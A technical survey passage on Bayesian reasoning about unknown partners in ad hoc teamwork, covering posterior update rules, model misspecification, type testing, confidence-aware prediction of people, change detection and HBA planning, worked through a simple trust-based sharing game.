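Some lists of types avoid this problem because they suit the game being played. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each listed type cooperates until its own set date or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the possible dates, its best response is to cooperate until some date and then defect, which is itself one of the listed types.

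Wyeth and colleagues go much further by constructing a single class that contains every strategy a computer could carry out, along with the best responses to reasonable beliefs over that class. Their main tool is an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when that program can consult the oracle too. This would normally lead to paradox, since a program could use the oracle to predict which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random in such cases, which makes both outputs equally likely and either answer acceptable.

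A computer can approximate the strategies in this class ever more closely, but it can never determine how close its current approximation is. The construction shows that consistent beliefs about equally sophisticated players are possible in principle, but it doesn't provide a list of types that an agent could use for ten rounds with a stranger. In practice, an agent should include some types that learn and respond to it, and should check during play whether any of its types still fits the observed actions.

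### Partners whose type changes at random

The convergence theorem also assumes that the partner keeps the same type. In an earlier experiment where people played against HBA, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy allowed for a person switching between several simple ways of playing.

The product rule can fail in this case. Suppose type A always plays action A, type B always plays action B, and the partner's type is redrawn each round with equal probability. Once the partner has played both actions, each type has assigned zero probability to one of them. Both products are then zero, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero.

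Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's alternative, the *sum posterior*, adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them:

$$L(H^t\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\pi(H^\tau,a^\tau,\theta).$$

In effect, each type gets points in every round according to the probability it gave the partner's action. In the example, type A gets one point each time the partner plays A, and type B gets one each time the partner plays B. Each type's share of the total approaches one half, which is correct.

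But this rule can give the wrong probabilities even when the partner never changes. Suppose the partner always plays A, and the agent considers type A and a type AB that plays either action with equal probability. Type A scores one point per round and type AB scores half a point. The posterior is therefore 2/3 for type A and 1/3 for type AB, whether after one round or a million, although the correct probabilities are 1 and 0. The product rule would give type A a probability of 0.999 after ten rounds.

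Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum rule finds the true proportions if average overlap and average stochasticity both approach zero over time. *Average overlap* measures how often the types' predictions agree. Each round in which at least two types gave the observed action a nonzero probability is scored as the average probability of that action across all types. Other rounds score zero, and the overlap is the average score over all rounds. *Average stochasticity* measures how far, on average, the probability of each type's most likely action is below 1, on a scale from 0 (fully deterministic) to 1 (uniformly random). In the example with types A and AB, overlap is 0.75 and stochasticity is 0.5, and neither ever falls.

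They argue that these conditions are often reasonable, because many learning programs experiment at random early on and become more predictable later, and because listing types that nearly always act alike wastes computing time. Still, the conditions exclude any partner that stays unpredictable. In the sharing game, with a reliable partner, overlap is about 0.66 and stochasticity is 0.45. If the agent used the sum rule with an even prior, its probability for "reliable" could never rise above 0.70, however many stakes the partner honoured. That probability would tend towards 0.69 with a reliable partner and 0.44 with an unreliable one. A full stake requires 0.79, so the agent would never make one.

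A non-uniform prior causes another difficulty. Albrecht and colleagues' proof leaves the prior out of its final step, which is harmless if the prior is uniform, as it is in their examples. But suppose the agent starts with a 90% belief in type A when types A and B occur equally often. Both types score about the same number of points, so the posterior stays near 90% forever. Under the product rule, evidence would eventually overcome a misleading prior, as long as the true type started with a positive probability.

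It is often better to keep the product rule and add a type that describes the mixture. Albrecht and colleagues mention this option, in which one complex type includes the simple ones. A type that plays A or B with equal probability describes the random alternation exactly, and no observation can eliminate it. Likewise, a sharing-game partner that becomes reliable or unreliable at random each round, with equal probability, is a partner that honours 67.5% of stakes. The sum rule suits types that are nearly deterministic, seldom act alike and occur in unknown proportions. It is of little use for a partner that changes once and stays changed, because it weights old and new behaviour equally.

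### Several partners whose types go together

So far each partner's type has been independent of everyone else's. Suppose instead that an agent has two partners and that, in each round, one is type A and the other is type B. Each partner is type A half the time. If the agent applies the sum rule to each partner separately and multiplies the results, it assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the four combinations. Two of those never occur, and the other two each occur half the time. The agent will therefore waste effort preparing for its partners to act alike.

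Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's *correlated posterior* instead scores whole combinations. For $m$ partners, it is

$$\Pr(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\mid H^t)=\eta\,P(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m)\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\;\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi_j(H^\tau,a_j^\tau,\theta_j),$$

where $\eta$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A combination scores in a given round only if it accounts for what all the partners did in that round. In the example, the two impossible combinations never score.

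This rule converges to the true proportions under the same conditions on overlap and stochasticity as the sum rule. With only one partner, the two rules are identical, so the correlated rule also gives 2/3 and 1/3 in the example with types A and AB. For five partners with ten possible types each, the correlated rule tracks 100,000 numbers, compared with 50 for the sum rule. The agent can save time by computing each type's action probabilities once and reusing them across combinations, but it still has to store all the combinations.

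If the partners' types are linked but fixed, the agent can put the link in its prior and use the product rule. For example, with two sharing-game partners from the same supplier, the agent might assign a probability of 0.45 to both being reliable, 0.45 to both being unreliable, and 0.05 to each of the mixed cases. If the first partner honours two stakes, the second partner's probability of being reliable rises from 0.50 to 0.78 before it has acted, just short of what a full stake requires. Linking partners can save a great deal of testing, but if the link does not exist, the agent may trust a partner it knows nothing about.

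### When the agent sees only part of what happens

All three rules require the agent to see its partner's actions. Suppose that in the sharing game it sees only a report of whether the partner honoured the stake, and the report is wrong 10% of the time. A reliable partner then produces a good report with probability

$$0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=0.86,$$

and an unreliable one with probability 0.42. Three good reports raise the probability of "reliable" to 0.90, slightly less than the 0.93 for three stakes that the agent saw the partner honour. A bad report after that lowers it to 0.67, whereas a broken promise that the agent saw for itself would have lowered it to 0.53. Bad news loses more of its force than good news, because reliable partners break so few promises that most bad reports about them are false. An agent that ignored the errors would be too quick to mistake an accident for hostility.

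In larger tasks, the agent may see neither its teammates' actions nor the full state of the world. *RecBayes* describes how an earlier system for ad hoc teamwork handled this. For each known team $k$, the agent keeps a separate belief $b_t^k(x)$ about which state $x$ the world is in. After taking action $a_t$ and making the observation $z_{t+1}$, it updates the probability of each team by

$$p_{t+1}(k)\;\propto\;p_t(k)\sum_{x,y}b_t^k(x)\,P^k(y\mid x,a_t)\,O^k(z_{t+1}\mid y,a_t).$$

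$P^k$ is the probability that the world moves from state $x$ to state $y$ when the agent works with team $k$, and $O^k$ is the probability of then observing $z_{t+1}$. The teammates' actions don't appear in the formula because $P^k$ already includes their effects. So the agent can identify a team from its effects on the world, such as a missing apple.

This calculation requires someone to write out $P^k$ and $O^k$ for every team, and its sum runs over every pair of states. The earlier system's largest test had 4,831 states, and its policies took up to 12 hours to compute. RecBayes replaces the calculation with a neural network. During training, the agent works with each team and records its own actions and observations, labelled with the team's identity. The network learns to process this record one step at a time and output a probability for every team. The agent doesn't need to see the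 full state or its teammates' actions, even in training.

The researchers tested this in two grid games, foraging for apples and hunting prey, with up to 970,200 states. The agent saw only a five-by-five patch around itself. In some tests it had to identify which of three strategies its teammates followed, in others which task they were doing (which side each agent should approach a target from), and in others both. By the end of the episodes, the network gave the highest probability to the correct answer in every setting.

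The researchers scored performance from 0, for an agent that moves at random, to 1, for the teammate that the agent replaced, and counted anything above 0.90 as near-optimal. One version of RecBayes reached this in 10 of 12 settings and another in 11. But the random agent was so slow that large differences in speed produce only small differences in score. When the better version had to identify the task in the larger foraging world, it scored 0.94 but took 34 steps on average, compared with 9 for the original teammate. In the larger hunting world, it scored 0.89 and took 59 steps, compared with the teammate's 12. An agent that knew the task from the start needed only 16 steps there, so most of the delay came from not knowing the task.

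A network trained this way also learns a prior from how often each team appears in its training records. RecBayes uses the same number of records for each team, so its prior is uniform. If some teams are more common in practice, the agent can multiply each output by that team's actual frequency and rescale the results to add up to 1. This correction doesn't work for a team that was missing from training, because the network assigns all the probability to known teams even when the agent has joined a team unlike any of them.

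## When no candidate type fits, or the type changes

Bayes' rule shares this limitation. The posterior always adds up to 1 across the listed types, so one of them ends up most probable even if none resembles the partner. A type can reach a probability of 99% even if it predicted the partner's actions poorly, as long as the others predicted them much worse.

Albrecht (2016), in *Learning to Distinguish Between Belief and Truth*, gives the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors against a person who cycles through rock, paper and scissors. The robot assumes that the person chooses each move with some fixed probability, and it learns that each probability is one third. It therefore expects to break even whatever it plays. A robot with the right model would win every round, but this one never discovers that its model is wrong, because the move frequencies match its predictions.

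### A partner who honours 70% of stakes

Suppose that in the sharing game the partner honours 70% of stakes, while the agent still considers only the reliable type (95%) and the unreliable type (40%). Each stake changes the logarithm of the odds of "reliable" against "unreliable" by an average of

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.95}{0.40}+0.3\ln\frac{0.05}{0.60}\approx-0.14,$$

so the belief drifts towards "unreliable". If the partner honours seven of the first ten stakes, the probability of "reliable" falls from 50% to 20%. If it honours 35 of the first 50, the agent becomes 99.9% sure that it is dealing with a partner who honours 40%.

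This may seem the wrong way round, since 70 is closer to 95 than to 40. But Bayes' rule in effect measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a true rate $r$ and a type's rate $\theta$ is

$$D(r\,\|\,\theta)=r\ln\frac{r}{\theta}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-\theta}.$$

The divergence is 0.18 for the unreliable type and 0.32 for the reliable type. The reliable type's divergence is larger because it gives a probability of only 5% to something that happens 30% of the time. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves the general result that when the truth is missing from the candidates, the posterior concentrates on those with the smallest divergence from it.

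In the long run, this particular mistake does no harm, because a full stake with a 70% partner loses 0.8 on average and the agent is right to stake nothing. The early rounds are riskier, because the agent will make a full stake if the partner honours the first two stakes. A 70% partner has a 49% chance of honouring both, compared with 16% for an unreliable partner.

Slightly better partners pose the lasting danger. The agent's belief drifts towards "reliable" for any partner who honours more than about 74% of stakes, but a full stake produces an average gain only if the partner honours more than 83%. If a partner honours 78%, then after 39 honoured stakes out of 50, the agent is 99.8% sure that the partner is reliable. It expects to gain 0.70 per round from full stakes but loses an average of 0.32.

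At the crossover near 74%, neither type is better than the other, but the agent usually won't stay undecided. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) shows that with two equally bad candidates, chance alone can make the posterior strongly favour one of them. After watching such a partner for 100 rounds of the sharing game, an agent has about a 73% chance of being more than 99% sure of one type.

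Stacking is an alternative that chooses the weights that would have best predicted held-out observations. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends it when a language model has generated the list of candidates, since there is then no reason to expect the list to include the truth. With a long record of the 70% partner, stacking would give the reliable type a weight of about 55%, making the weighted average of the two predictions 70%. It is less suited to first meetings, because after a single honoured stake it would put all the weight on "reliable", the type that best predicted the only available observation.

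A less demanding remedy is to add a type just below the point where the decision changes. If the agent also lists a partner who honours 75% of stakes, any partner who honours up to about 87% is closer to that type or the unreliable one than to the reliable one. The agent then avoids lasting losses with the 78% partner, but forgoes up to about 0.2 per round with partners who honour between 83% and 87%.

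### Testing whether a type is true

Adding types helps only with partners that someone anticipated. Albrecht and colleagues therefore built a test that an agent can run during the interaction to check whether a given type could plausibly have produced the partner's actions. The agent can test each listed type, or the predictive probabilities, which amount to a single combined type.

After each round, the agent draws an action from the hypothesised type, given the real history so far. Over time, this gives it an artificial record to set beside the partner's real one. It then scores both records for how well they fit the type. Write $\pi^\tau(a)$ for the probability that the type gave to action $a$ in round $\tau$, and $a^\tau$ for the action in the record. Albrecht and colleagues used three scores:

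$$z_1=\frac1t\sum_{\tau}\frac{\pi^\tau(a^\tau)}{\max_a\pi^\tau(a)},\qquad z_2=\frac1t\sum_{\tau}\Big(1-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^\tau}\big|\pi^\tau(a^\tau)-\pi^\tau(a)\big|\Big),$$

$$z_3=\sum_a\min\big(\text{observed share of }a,\ \text{average predicted share of }a\big).$$

The score $z_1$ is high if the recorded actions were nearly as probable under the type as its most probable actions, and $z_2$ is high if they were about as probable as actions the type would produce. The score $z_3$ measures how closely the overall action frequencies match the type's. For example, if a partner honours seven stakes out of ten, its $z_1$ under the reliable type is 0.72, whereas a truly reliable partner would average 0.95.

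The agent still has to know how large a gap could arise by chance. The test statistic $T$ is the difference between the real and artificial records' scores, averaged over the rounds so far. To learn how $T$ behaves when the type is correct, the agent generates, say, 50 more artificial records and compares each with the first one. It fits a curve to the 50 results. Early in the interaction they are often lopsided, so Albrecht and colleagues fit a skew-normal distribution, which is a bell curve with an extra parameter for asymmetry. They then approximate the p-value by

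$$p\approx\frac{f(T_{\text{observed}})}{f(\text{peak})},$$

where $f$ is the height of the fitted curve, and reject the type if $p$ is below 0.01.

The researchers first tried this on behaviours that chose actions with arbitrary probabilities and ignored the other player. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds, and gave the agent the correct hypothesis in half of them. With most combinations of scores, the agent made the right decision in close to 100% of rounds, even with 20 possible actions. With $z_3$ alone, however, it rarely detected a wrong hypothesis, because the long-run frequencies of all these behaviours are similar. Adding $z_2$ helped, but the agent then needed much more evidence to reject a wrong hypothesis when there were many possible actions. Combinations that included $z_1$ had neither problem.

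But an average over 10,000 rounds reveals little about the first ten. In the sharing game, counting broken promises shows how much evidence a test needs. A reliable partner breaks three or more promises out of ten about 1.2% of the time, and an unreliable partner keeps seven or more about 5.5% of the time. A partner that keeps 70% of its promises will typically keep seven out of ten, which isn't enough to rule out either type at the 1% level, but 14 out of 20 would rule out both.

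The results were also weaker for partners that reacted to the agent. Albrecht and colleagues used the generated types from their 78 games, and the test generally accepted correct hypotheses but had mixed success at rejecting wrong ones. Because the agent only watched, it saw nothing of a decision-tree branch that depended on an action it never took, and a hypothesis that was wrong only in that branch passed the test. When the agent acted at random instead, accuracy improved significantly, most of all for decision trees. Accuracy stayed fairly low for neural networks, partly because some had almost identical action probabilities. Acting at random is also risky when some actions can lead to large losses.

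If the test keeps rejecting every type, Albrecht suggests that the agent either look for a better model or fall back on a safe policy that needs hardly any model. In the sharing game, the safe policy is to stake nothing. A single rejection is a weaker reason to do either, because an agent that tests after every action has many chances of a false alarm.

### When a wrong type does no harm

A rejected type may still be good enough to act on, as the 70% partner showed. Albrecht and colleagues worked out when this is guaranteed for tasks where the agent only has to reach a finished state. They compared the real agent, which plans using its list of candidate types, with an ideal one that always knows its partner's type.

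A probabilistic bisimulation sorts the states of the task into groups that meet three conditions: both agents start in the same group, finished states are grouped only with other finished states, and whenever the two agents are in the same group, they have the same probability of moving next to any given group. If such a sorting exists, the real agent has exactly the ideal agent's chance of finishing within any number of steps, because at every step the two are equally likely to be in each group. The real agent can make false predictions and even take different actions, as long as its probabilities of moving between groups match the ideal agent's.

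Without a bisimulation, the agent may finish late or never. In one example, the partner alternates between L and R, starting with L, and the task is to choose the same action as the partner once. The agent's list contains a type that always plays R and one that repeats L, R, R. Each predicts the partner's action correctly only about half the time, but after the partner's opening L the agent correctly expects R, so it finishes by the second round. An agent that knew the pattern would have finished in the first. If the only listed type instead plays R, L, R, L, the agent always expects to succeed but chooses the wrong action every time and never finishes. Albrecht and colleagues call a list that can trap an agent in this way *critical*. They suggest including a model that learns from the partner's actions, which would eventually learn the pattern.

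Existing software can check for a bisimulation efficiently, but it needs the partner's true type as input, so an agent facing a stranger can't run the check. A designer can still use it to test whether a short list of candidate types would work for a range of suspected partners.

### Deciding how far to trust a model of a person

A third possibility lies between trusting a model and rejecting it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, describe a robot that keeps using its model of a person but adjusts how precise the predictions are. Their main example is a small quadcopter that crosses a room where someone is walking. It assumes that the person is heading for a goal $g$, and that in position $x$ they choose step $u$ with probability

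$$P(u\mid x;\beta,g)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;g)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u';g)}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the value of the step to the person, in this case minus the length of the walk that starts with that step. Suppose there are two steps to choose from, and one makes the walk a metre shorter. With $\beta=10$, the robot gives the shorter walk's step a probability of 99.995%. With $\beta=0.05$, it gives that step 51%. At $\beta=0$, it treats all steps as equally likely.

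Cognitive scientists usually read $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues read it as the robot's confidence in its own model. Someone who walks around a spill that the robot can't see may look irrational, but the fault lies in the robot's map. The robot therefore starts with about ten possible values of $\beta$ and updates a probability for each after every step:

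$$b^{t+1}(\beta)\;\propto\;P(u^t\mid x^t;\beta,g)\,b^t(\beta).$$

Direct steps towards the goal make high values of $\beta$ more likely, and detours make low values more likely. The robot averages over $\beta$ to predict where the person will be at each future moment. It rejects any point on its own path where the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 1%. The predicted positions form a narrow band when confidence is high, so the robot can pass fairly close to it. As confidence drops, the predictions spread out in all directions, more of the room fails the 1% test, and the robot stays further away.

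The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared an adaptive robot, which adjusted $\beta$, with two robots that fixed $\beta$ at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three robots did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person. The adaptive robot also reached its goal sooner. When people visited two known goals and then an unknown one, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

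Oddly, the permanently unsure robot came closer to people in the spill test. A plausible reason is that a very wide prediction puts little probability on any one spot, so dangerous spots can fall below the 1% threshold. If so, a vaguer prediction doesn't always make the robot more cautious. The test also used recordings of people, who couldn't react to the simulated robot. The researchers flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration. The 1% is also only an estimate from the model, whereas the loss limits in a later section hold even if the model is wrong.

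The adjustment also works with several possible goals, if the robot keeps a joint belief over goals and $\beta$. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extends the method to several robots and people, with a separate confidence value for each person.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied the idea to a neural network that predicts how a human driver will steer and accelerate. The network outputs a bell curve for each, and low confidence widens the curve. In one recorded scene, a driver made a U-turn from the far lane as a simulated self-driving car approached at 21 metres per second. With the adjustment, the car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped comfortably, whereas without it the car detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed. The result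 was similar when a driver ran a stop sign. The researchers picked these two scenes because the network was likely to fail in them, and they tuned the lowest confidence level by hand on them. They didn't report how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) drove a real robot among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions of where people might go covered most of the free floor and left it little room to move. The researchers fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone standing still. They still saw near misses, which they blamed on tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. People also changed course in response to the robot, which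 the model doesn't allow for.

### When the partner changes

When a person reaches one goal and sets off for another, their earlier steps become poor evidence of their current goal, even if they have acted rationally throughout. Lu and colleagues handled this by resetting the belief to uniform whenever someone left a goal. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), type-based methods typically assume that each teammate keeps one type and that the list of candidate types contains a good description of it.

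In the sharing game, this assumption leads to larger losses when the partner has a long good record. Suppose the game continues past ten rounds, and the partner honours 20 stakes and breaks every promise after that. An agent using the ordinary product rule keeps making full stakes through seven broken promises and loses 35 units.

The agent can instead give old evidence less weight. If it reduces the weight of every past observation by 20% each round, the weights $1+0.8+0.8^2+\dots$ add up to 5, so it never has more than five rounds' worth of evidence. Its belief in "reliable" can't rise above 98.7%, and after a long good record, one broken promise is enough to make it stop playing for full stakes. But the agent can never tell similar partners apart. If it starts with even odds between a partner who honours 80% of promises and one who honours 90%, five rounds' worth of evidence typically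 raises its belief in the correct type to only about 55%, however long the agent and its partner interact.

Another method assumes that the partner's type may be redrawn before each round with some probability $\alpha$. After the usual Bayesian update, the agent sets

$$p'(\theta)=(1-\alpha)\,p(\theta)+\alpha\,w(\theta),$$

where $w$ is the prior. This is the fixed-share rule, which *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) traces to work by Herbster and Warmuth. With $\alpha=0$ it is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with $\alpha=1$ the agent returns to its prior every round and learns nothing. Fisac and colleagues, and Nakamura and Bansal, use much the same step to keep their confidence estimates up to date.

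| Switching probability | Highest belief in "reliable" | Honoured stakes in a row before a full stake | Broken promises in a row that end full stakes, after 20 honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 100% | 2 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 84% | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 77% | never | – |

Even a switching probability of 1% removes most of the danger, and it doesn't delay the first full stake. At 10%, the agent goes back to small stakes for at least two rounds when a reliable partner occasionally breaks a promise, and forgoes 1.26 on average. At 30%, the agent never trusts anyone enough to make a full stake, because the partner may have changed since the last round. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that the penalty for a badly chosen fixed switching rate grows in proportion to the length of the interaction, and describes ways to model the rate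 instead.

The agent can also keep all its evidence until it detects a change in the partner's behaviour, then start again from the prior. Faster detection means more false alarms. If the agent resets after one broken promise, it places 1.7 full stakes with a newly unreliable partner before resetting and loses 4.3 units, on average. However, a reliable partner triggers a false alarm about every 20 rounds. If the agent waits for two broken promises in a row, false alarms come only about every 420 rounds, but the average loss rises to 11.6 units.

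More elaborate detectors look for a change in the whole pattern of evidence. ConvCPD, a system in the ad hoc teamwork survey, turns the likelihoods of the listed types over time into an image and uses a neural network to look for an abrupt change in it. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on two simulated robot arms that shared a table. One arm changed its behaviour partway through, for instance from handing objects over to blocking the way. After the change, a robot that couldn't detect it had 2.34 near-contacts per episode, while robots with detectors averaged 1.11.

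Faster detection didn't clearly make the robots safer. The best unaided detector detected 86% of changes within three steps and the worst 30%, yet all the detectors led to between 0.99 and 1.29 near-contacts. In a second experiment with longer episodes, the robot without detection had 2.4 near-contacts, slightly fewer than the 2.6 for a robot that was told exactly when the change happened. The robot that was told switched plans so abruptly that it briefly moved into the danger zone. So the 52% reduction in the main experiment may depend on the set-up, and how a robot responds to a change seems to matter at least as much as how soon it detects the change.

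All these methods assume that when an agent changes type does not depend on what it has at stake. This assumption fails for a partner who behaves well until the stakes are high and then deliberately changes.

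## Choosing actions from the whole distribution

The simplest way for an agent to choose an action from a posterior over types is the most-likely-type rule, where it picks the type with the highest posterior probability and acts as if that type were certainly right. HBA instead weights every type by its probability, so an unlikely type can still change the decision if a mistake about it would have serious consequences.

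### How HBA scores an action

HBA works out an expected payoff for each action it could take and chooses the action with the highest, picking at random if there is a tie. With a single partner $j$, Albrecht and colleagues define the expected payoff of action $a_i$ in state $s$ after history $H$ by two equations:

$$E_s^{a_i}(H)=\sum_{\theta_j}\Pr(\theta_j\mid H)\sum_{a_j}\pi_j(H,a_j,\theta_j)\;Q_s^{(a_i,a_j)}(H),$$

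$$Q_s^{a}(H)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\Big[u_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a_i'}E_{s'}^{a_i'}\big(\langle H,a,s'\rangle\big)\Big].$$

The outer sum in the first equation runs over the partner's possible types and weights each by its posterior probability. The inner sum runs over the actions the partner might take and weights each by the probability that type assigns to it. $Q$ is the value of the resulting joint action $a=(a_i,a_j)$. With several partners, HBA multiplies their action probabilities.

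The second equation averages over the states that could come next. For each state, it adds the immediate payoff $u_i$ and the best expected payoff from that state onwards, with the latter multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later payoffs count less. The expression $\langle H,a,s'\rangle$ is the old history with the new actions and state added.

The second equation uses the first with a longer history, so HBA recomputes its posterior at every point in every future it evaluates. It therefore averages over its possible future posteriors as well as over types and actions.

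Suppose two rounds of the sharing game remain and the partner has honoured one stake, so that the agent is 70% sure of "reliable" and a full stake is worth −0.28. If the agent stakes nothing, it will face the last round with the same belief and can expect 0 at best. If it stakes 0.1, it expects to lose 0.03 now. But there is a 79% chance that the partner honours the stake, which would raise the belief to 85% and make a full stake in the last round worth 0.20. If the partner breaks the promise, the agent will stake nothing. The small stake is therefore worth

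$$-0.03+0.79\times0.20\approx+0.13.$$

A full stake now would reveal the same information, but it is worth −0.12 overall because the agent risks ten times as much. An agent that planned with its belief frozen at 70% would find neither stake worthwhile. HBA needs no separate rule for experimenting because its equations already include the value of information, which is the later payoff that an action's result makes possible.

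The algorithm's name comes from the two equations. The first is one player's part of Harsanyi's equilibrium for Bayesian games, and the second is the equation Richard Bellman published in 1957 for planning a sequence of decisions. The agent can use them as soon as it has a list of types, but Albrecht and colleagues note that nobody knows in advance exactly how well the agent will do.

### The cost of looking ahead

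In practice, HBA often stops the recursion at a fixed depth, which can affect what the agent does. At the start of the sharing game, with an even prior, the agent stakes nothing if it looks three or fewer rounds ahead, but stakes a small amount if it looks four rounds ahead.

The sharing game shows why computing time grows exponentially with depth. Each round can go five ways: no stake, a small stake that the partner honours or breaks, or a full stake that the partner honours or breaks. Over ten rounds that makes about 9.8 million sequences. In this game, neither type's behaviour depends on the order of events, so the agent can treat all histories with the same numbers of honoured and broken promises as one, which leaves at most 66 cases in any round. If a type can react to anything in the history, the agent can't merge histories this way. Adding agents also increases the number of sequences.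 Four agents with five moves each have 625 joint actions per step and about 244 million sequences over three steps, before accounting for the effects of chance on the state.

Albrecht and colleagues recommend sampling for complex tasks. The agent draws a type from its posterior, simulates one possible future with that type controlling the partner, and records the total payoff. It repeats this many times and averages the results for each of its own first actions. The precision of each average depends on the number of simulations and how much payoffs vary, and much less on the number of possible futures.

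Payoffs vary a lot when a rare event causes a large loss. With 100 simulations of a single full stake after one honoured stake, the estimated payoff is positive about 12% of the time, although the true value is −0.28. If a dangerous type has a probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 simulations includes it. A cautious agent could deliberately simulate such types and correct for their low probability when it averages the results.

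### Betting on the most likely type

The most-likely-type rule avoids much of this computation because the agent plans against only one type. In the sharing game, suppose the agent opens with a stake of 0.1 and the partner honours it. "Reliable" is now the most likely type, at 70%, and the best response to a reliable partner is a full stake of 1. An agent following the rule therefore stakes 1, even though the bet's expected value is −0.28.

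If the agent commits to full stakes for the remaining nine rounds at that point, its expected total for the game is −1.78. If it instead makes two small stakes, and commits to eight full ones only if the partner honours both, it expects +0.67. (Stopping at once when the partner breaks the first promise raises this to 0.75.)

These two plans differ only in when the agent commits. The agent doesn't revise its belief afterwards in either plan, and this causes most of the first plan's loss. An agent that reapplies the most-likely-type rule every round stops as soon as "unreliable" becomes the more probable type, and its expected payoff is +1.62. HBA, which plans to the end of the game, has an expected payoff of +1.86.

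| Plan | Reliable partner | Unreliable partner | Even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One small stake; if honoured, nine full stakes | +6.06 | −9.62 | −1.78 |
| Two small stakes; if both honoured, eight full stakes | +5.19 | −3.85 | +0.67 |
| Most-likely-type rule, updated every round | +5.54 | −2.29 | +1.62 |
| HBA, planning to the end | +4.95 | −1.23 | +1.86 |

Expected total over ten rounds.

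HBA starts with small stakes and moves to full stakes after the partner keeps two promises. It gives up if the partner breaks either of the first two. If the first broken promise comes a little later, HBA usually returns to small stakes for a while, and it gives up after a second broken promise. It earns about 0.6 less than the updated most-likely-type rule with a reliable partner and loses about 1.1 less with an unreliable one.

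Whether the two rules disagree depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability of "reliable", $G$ the expected gain from a full stake with a reliable partner, and $C$ the expected loss from one with an unreliable partner. A full stake is worthwhile in its own round when

$$pG>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{C+G}.$$

In the sharing game, $G=0.70$ and $C=2.60$, which gives a threshold of 79%. The most-likely-type rule switches at 50% whatever the payoffs. The two rules therefore conflict when the probability the agent assigns to "reliable" is between 50% and 79%, and agree when it is above 79% or below 50%.

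If $C=G$, both rules would switch at 50% and always choose the same stake in a given round. This would happen if a broken promise cost about 2.1 times the stake instead of five times. If a broken promise cost only the stake, the threshold would fall to 18%, and the most-likely-type rule would be too cautious. If misplaced trust cost a thousand times what well-placed trust gained, even a 99% belief would be too weak to justify trust.

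With more than two types, the most likely one can have a probability below 50%. Suppose the agent assigns 40% to "reliable" and 30% to each of two unreliable types that run different programs. The most-likely-type rule picks "reliable", though the partner has a 60% chance of being unreliable. If both unreliable programs honour 40% of stakes, a full stake has an expected value of −1.28.

Another shortcut is to draw one type at random from the posterior and plan against it. Albrecht and colleagues assumed this when they computed some of their automatic priors, and considered it a reasonable approximation in many cases. After one honoured stake, an agent using this shortcut would still make the bad full stake 70% of the time.

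### Preparing for the average partner

Both rules respond to what the partner does. An agent can also use its probabilities just once, to prepare one way of behaving that does well on average across the partners it expects. In the sharing game with an even prior, an agent that must use the same stake in every round does best to stake nothing and earns 0, whereas HBA's expected payoff is 1.86.

The average partner also depends on how researchers weight the possible partners. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes the common practice of training an agent on a set of partners that are all equally likely to appear. The paper instead chooses the mix of partners by a minimax criterion, which guards against the worst case. This produced the most robust policies in its tests, even when the teammates adapted. The tests included a cooking game in which agents see only part of the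 kitchen.

An agent can plan in advance and still respond to evidence. HBA's whole plan for the sharing game could be written before the first round as a list of what to do after every possible history. The agent does worse when it keeps weighting the types by its original prior after the partner's actions have made some of them much less likely.

### When any teammate may be an adversary

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) base a method on that difference in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. Computer scientists call a failure Byzantine if a component keeps running but may do anything, including the most harmful thing possible. A robot in a team might fail this way because of a fault or because an attacker has taken control, and its teammates would not know which robot was affected.

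In this model, each agent has a type $\theta^i$, which is 0 if it is loyal and 1 if an adversary controls it. The types are drawn at random at the start of an episode and stay fixed until it ends. The adversary replaces the actions of the agents it controls with its own. The adversary knows the types, but the loyal agents don't.

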